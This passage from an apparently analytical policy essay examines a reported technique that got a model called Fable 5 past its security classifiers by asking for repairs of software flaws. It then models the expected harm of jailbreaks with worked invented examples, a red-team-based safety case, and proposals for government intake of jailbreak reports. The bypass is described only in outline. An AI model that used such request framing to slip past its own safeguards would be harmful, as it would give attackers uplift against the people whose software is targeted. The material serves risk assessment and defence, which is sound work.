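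There are some reasons to think the technique wouldn't have gone much further. Kahn notes that Mythos was unusual because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack on its own, and the reported technique did not unlock this ability. Requests for repairs naturally produce repairs, so someone who wanted a chain of exploits would probably have to make requests that the classifiers recognise more easily.

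But finding a subtle flaw can be the hardest part of an attack. If Fable 5 had repaired flaws that no other public model could find, an attacker might have learned from the repairs where the flaws were and used another tool for the rest of the attack. The technique could then have helped attackers considerably without getting Fable 5 to write an exploit.

thezvi proposes a test that could have decided the matter. The testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

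The test would need the original classifiers, the same time limit for everyone and a fixed number of attempts. Ideally, it would also score finding the flaw separately from exploiting it, because the possible results have quite different implications.

| Result for Fable 5 with the technique | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| It finds no more of the flaws than Opus 4.8 does | The technique added little, as Anthropic held |
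| It finds flaws that Opus 4.8 misses but produces no exploits | The technique opened part of Mythos 5's ability, and attackers would need other tools for the rest |
| It finds the flaws and produces working exploits | The officials' main fear was justified |

Testing a single flaw of this kind wouldn't be enough. If Fable 5 exploited none of 40 such flaws, the testers could be 95% confident that the technique worked on at most about 7% of similar ones. The technique might still work occasionally, but this result would be far better evidence than a replication on flaws that every model can exploit.

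Few organisations could have run this test, because it requires access to Mythos 5 and a supply of dangerous, unpatched flaws. Anthropic had both, and it spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government. It reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That conclusion may rest on a test of this kind or only on the examples in Amazon's report. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published results from such a test.

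On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its *System Card* (2026). Less than three months after the shutdown, customers could openly ask for much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a workaround to get. This suggests Anthropic sincerely considered the behaviour low-risk. But other models had also improved since June, so a decision that was safe in September might not have been safe when Fable 5 first came out.

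## Combining the parts into a risk estimate

Nobody in the Fable 5 dispute published an estimate of how much harm the bypass was likely to cause. The parties argued about how narrow it was, what other models could do and who might have used it, but none of these settles the question alone. A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

expected added harm = attackers × share who obtain the technique in time × chance that it works within their budget × uplift × chance that nobody stops them × harm per completed attack

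The attackers are people who intend this kind of harm over some period, such as the next year. The chance that the technique works is the point on the curve of success against tries where the attacker runs out of money or patience. Uplift here is how much a working, uninterrupted jailbreak raises the attacker's chance of completing the attack.

### Two invented reports

Reports A and B concern the same kind of attack. Report A describes a prompt posted on social media that nearly always works, but the model only explains things that an attacker could easily find elsewhere. Report B describes an awkward, little-known technique that usually fails, but when it works, it gives real help with difficult steps.

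| Factor | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the next year | 200 | 200 |
| Share who obtain the technique in time | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that it works within their budget | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Uplift | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Chance that nobody stops them | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Expected extra completed attacks** | **0.008** | **0.075** |

Report B carries about ten times the risk of report A, even though A's 95% success rate would attract more attention. B's uplift is 500 times A's, while A's other factors combined are only about 50 times B's. A would be the greater risk if it concerned attacks more than ten times as harmful as B's.

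If the factors overlap, the estimate counts some obstacles twice. The models in RAND's hacking trial still refused some requests, so multiplying its uplift figures by the chance that a jailbreak works would count those refusals again. Anthropic's trials suit the formula better because they used models without safeguards.

The formula also assumes that an attacker who is caught loses the model's help but can carry on with other tools. That is true if the attacker is banned but not if they are arrested, so the formula overstates the added harm if using the jailbreak makes arrest more likely.

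### Skilled attackers and misleading averages

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated, which is rare. Suppose 10 of report B's 200 attackers are skilled and the other 190 are amateurs.

| | 10 skilled attackers | 190 amateurs | Average of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the technique in time | 80% (8 people) | 1% (2 people) | 5% |
| Get it to work | 87% | 27% | 30% |
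| Avoid being stopped | 88% | 48% | 50% |

The averages are the same as in report B. But most people who obtain the technique are now skilled, and they are good at getting it to work and avoiding bans, so the result depends on how much this small group gains from the model. In the next table, the average uplift over all 200 attackers is always 5 percentage points.

| Uplift for skilled attackers | Uplift for amateurs | Expected extra completed attacks |
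|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.3 points | 0.014 |
| 1.2 points | 5.2 points | 0.087 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 0.32 |
| 20 points | 4.2 points | 1.24 |

The simple product gives 0.075 in every case. Skilled attackers often need less help, and when their uplift is 1.2 points, this nearly cancels their other advantages. But a strong model may help a trained person from a related field much more than it helps an amateur, in which case the simple product is far too low.

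An estimator can avoid much of this error by making a separate calculation for each group and adding the results. Another remedy is to estimate the chance of completing each step only for attackers who completed the previous one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses expert estimates of these chances to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Its model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The model assumes that attackers already have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so it leaves out the effort of jailbreaking.

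### Rare disasters and undiscovered jailbreaks

The harm per completed attack should be an average that includes disasters, which may account for most of it. Suppose an attack usually costs its victims $1 million, but one in a thousand costs $10 billion. The average is then about $11 million, with more than 90% of it from the rare disaster. Someone who studied 200 past attacks would have an 82% chance of finding no disasters, in which case they would estimate the average at $1 million. The human experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted gave similarly lopsided estimates for a ransomware scenario, with the average total risk higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

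The product also covers only the reported technique, although one jailbreak is evidence that others exist, especially if the testers found it quickly. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is sturdy, meaning that an expert team would find a new jailbreak about once every 400 hours, and a 20% chance that it is leaky, with a new jailbreak about every 10 hours. An outside team then finds one within 8 hours. This would happen about 55% of the time with a leaky model and 2% of the time with a sturdy one, so the probability that the model is leaky rises from 20% to 87%. Blocking the reported technique doesn't improve the developer's other safeguards.

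This is the sound part of the officials' argument in June, that a minor bypass may be a sign of worse ones. But the strength of that sign depends on how many people looked for a bypass. If fifty teams had each spent eight hours looking and the developer knew only that at least one had succeeded, the probability would rise to only 28%.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Nobody knows the factors as exactly as the two invented reports suggest. For each factor in report B, the table gives a range that the estimator is 90% sure contains the true value.

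| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 200 | 800 | 27% |
| Share who obtain the technique | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Chance that it works | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Uplift | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Chance that nobody stops them | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3% |

Modellers usually combine such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (so that a figure is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low), 90% of the results fall between about 0.005 and 1.1 extra attacks, a 200-fold range. The average is 0.28, almost four times the original 0.075, because the high results lie much further from the middle than the low ones.

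The errors may not be independent. An estimator who underrates attackers in general will probably get every factor wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case, where all the factors are high or low together, the 90% range runs from 0.0003 to 19.

The last column of the table shows how much each factor contributes to the spread on a logarithmic scale. Most jailbreak papers focus on the attack success rate, which helps estimate a factor that contributes only 7% here. Even a perfect measurement of that rate would barely narrow the estimate, but a good uplift trial could narrow it noticeably.

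The ranking of the two reports is more reliable than either risk estimate. Even if report A's uplift is also uncertain by a factor of five in each direction, there is about a 91% chance that report B carries the greater risk. This assumes that report A's other factors are known, except for the number of attackers, which is the same for both reports.

### The 2025 safety case

The published method closest to this calculation is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs argues that a chatbot with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year.

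The estimate starts with a red-team test. Experts write harmful requests that represent the whole path to an attack, and skilled red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The test produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got the model to fulfill over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

To avoid wasting the red-teamers' time, the developer leaves their accounts open. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

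The developer then combines the curves with estimates from experts and from tests of the model's abilities:

- the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage per successful attempt, D;
- how long attackers keep going before they give up;
- the chance of success after t days of work, both without the model and with an unguarded version of it, p_unguarded(t);
- the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded version, Q.

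The yearly risk is a × D × the average chance of success, taken over how long different attackers persist. If E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker facing safeguards therefore makes the same progress as one without them, but later, and many give up before they get far. (The printed formula for the risk without any model uses the unguarded model's curve, apparently by mistake.)

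The figures below are invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. A day of an attacker's work involves two requests, and getting each one past the safeguards adds half a day, so a day's progress takes two days.

| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
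| 60 days | 25 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 5 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.30** | **2.20** | **0.59** |

The unguarded model adds 1.9 successful attacks a year and the guarded one adds 0.3, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the added risk.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because novices need time to complete an attack. The developer promises to respond within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works, so the risk stays below the limit. The researchers chose one month arbitrarily, and acknowledge that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

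They list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false", and say developers can make all of them cautious. The weakest is probably that the number of attempts per year is fixed, because a famous jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The model also treats attempts as independent, although one shared jailbreak could help many attackers at once.

The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out the skilled attackers who can account for most of the total risk. It also assumes that attackers keep using the model however much the safeguards slow them down. If getting past the safeguards took long enough, a real attacker would stop using the model, but the formula would give a negative uplift, as if the model were protecting the public.

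Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. As the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, the main attraction is that developers could set thresholds for safeguard tests and openly base release decisions on them. Specialists in safety assurance, the field that safety cases come from, are more critical of how AI researchers have borrowed the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds "significant limitations" in this work, although its case study is about deceptive models and weapons capabilities, not jailbreaks.

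### What the risk modellers say

In September 2026, the French non-profit SaferAI and several partners published the results of a workshop with 22 experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are frank about the weaknesses of risk models, even though several of these researchers build them.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their factors as independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Five factors have ten pairs that could be correlated, the six in the product above have 15, and ten have 45. Estimating every correlation would add guesses that might make the result even less certain, which they see as a strong reason to use few factors.

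Extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. Workshop participants doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with such poor data. They preferred to combine several weak sources into an estimate that is right to within an order of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different totals for yearly damage even though the same safeguard prevents the most damage in both, and that shared result may be more useful than an accurate total.

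Many of these models may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because nobody can include every way of causing harm. But a model can also overestimate the risk from the scenarios it does include, so a low total isn't necessarily an underestimate.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to decide which flaw to fix first, but that setting or enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. For report B, that means using 0.075 to compare it with other reports, but a figure closer to 1.1 to decide whether the risk is tolerable.

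Checking the risk models is the hardest problem, because the catastrophes they are meant to predict haven't happened. The workshop's partial solution was to test individual parts, for instance by comparing a model's uplift figures with the results of randomised trials. Participants also wanted modellers to record their assumptions and update their estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model.

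### Invented precision or a rough band

One objection is that a figure like 0.075 is worse than a rough label, because most of the inputs are guesses but the result looks like a measurement, and people will repeat it without the caveats. Someone who wants a particular answer can also get it by adjusting the uplift, which few outsiders can check. Anthropic's draft severity scale implies less precision, since it sorts jailbreaks into only five levels. Even Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

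Defenders of numbers can reply that choosing a label requires similar guesses but leaves them unstated. Murray and colleagues argue that detailed figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree. If one expert estimates 0.01 attacks and another estimates 1, they may find that they disagree only about uplift, and look for better evidence on that. If they had only rated the risk "medium" and "critical", they would have a much harder time finding the source of their disagreement.

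The reply best supports calculating the risk, and the objection is strongest against publishing the result as a single figure. An estimator can therefore do the calculation and publish a range. For report B, a fair summary would be "between one extra attack in 200 years and one a year, depending mostly on uplift, the number of attackers and how many of them get the technique".

### Patching, restricting or withdrawing a model

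A response is justified if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, including the losses to customers and defenders who no longer get useful help. Suppose the developer can block report B's technique within two weeks, and the expected 0.075 attacks are spread evenly over the year. The costs in the table are again invented.

| Response | Cost | Extra attacks prevented | Worthwhile if the average attack costs more than |
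|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the technique | $0.4 million | 0.072 | $5.5 million |
| Also limit the model to verified customers until the patch is ready | $2 million | a further 0.0023 | $870 million |
| Withdraw the model until the patch is ready, instead of limiting it | $50 million | a further 0.0029 | $17 billion |

Patching is worthwhile even to prevent fairly ordinary crime. Restricting access for two weeks is justified only if an attack would do much more harm, and withdrawal only if the harm would be something like an epidemic. Withdrawal is even harder to justify if restriction is possible, because it prevents only about 0.0006 more attacks for another $48 million, which is worthwhile only if the average attack costs more than $83 billion. For report A, patching is worthwhile only if an attack costs more than about $55 million, so the patch could probably wait for the next regular update.

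Several things could lower these thresholds. Using the average of 0.28 attacks instead of 0.075 would cut them all to about a quarter. If someone has just published the technique, many attacks may come in the first two weeks, which makes a temporary restriction more valuable. If the finding suggests that the model is leaky, a single patch prevents less of the total harm. Withdrawing the model until its safeguards are rebuilt might then be justified, even if the reported technique is nearly harmless.

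The people who decide may also weigh the consequences wrongly. A developer bears the cost of a withdrawal, while other people suffer most of the harm from an attack, so developers will tend to act too late. Officials who order a withdrawal bear almost none of its cost but may be blamed if an attack happens, so they may act too early. This is a good reason to agree on the thresholds before a jailbreak report arrives.

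### CNAS's proposals

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a permanent US government process for jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers monthly to assess whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also receive new reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other companies' models. In the Fable 5 case, this would have independently checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same results.

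CNAS would have the government rate each jailbreak on four axes:

- **universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields;
- **depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent;
- **unlocks:** how dangerous the output is and whether attackers could already get it elsewhere;
- **diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

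Diffusion corresponds roughly to the share of attackers who obtain the technique, and what the jailbreak unlocks corresponds roughly to uplift and harm per attack. Depth is a useful addition to the axes of Anthropic's scale, since a jailbreak that works only for single answers helps an attacker much less than one that works on an agent. But the axes leave out how many people want to carry out such an attack and how likely the developer is to stop them.

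The proposed responses range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader corrections to the safeguards and limiting access to people with verified identities in between. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce the harm from any model. CNAS says higher risk warrants a stronger and faster response, but doesn't say what rating would justify each response. It also wants the process to authorise public disclosure, which could keep dangerous prompts secret but would give officials a say over when researchers may publish.

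A standing intake process would also help with the reporting problems that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. The government has since acted first on incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that in October a White House task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

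The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for incidents during training and testing. It recommends notifying the government, but covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the AI agent to take. It therefore excludes actions that an attacker directs an agent to take by using a jailbreak.
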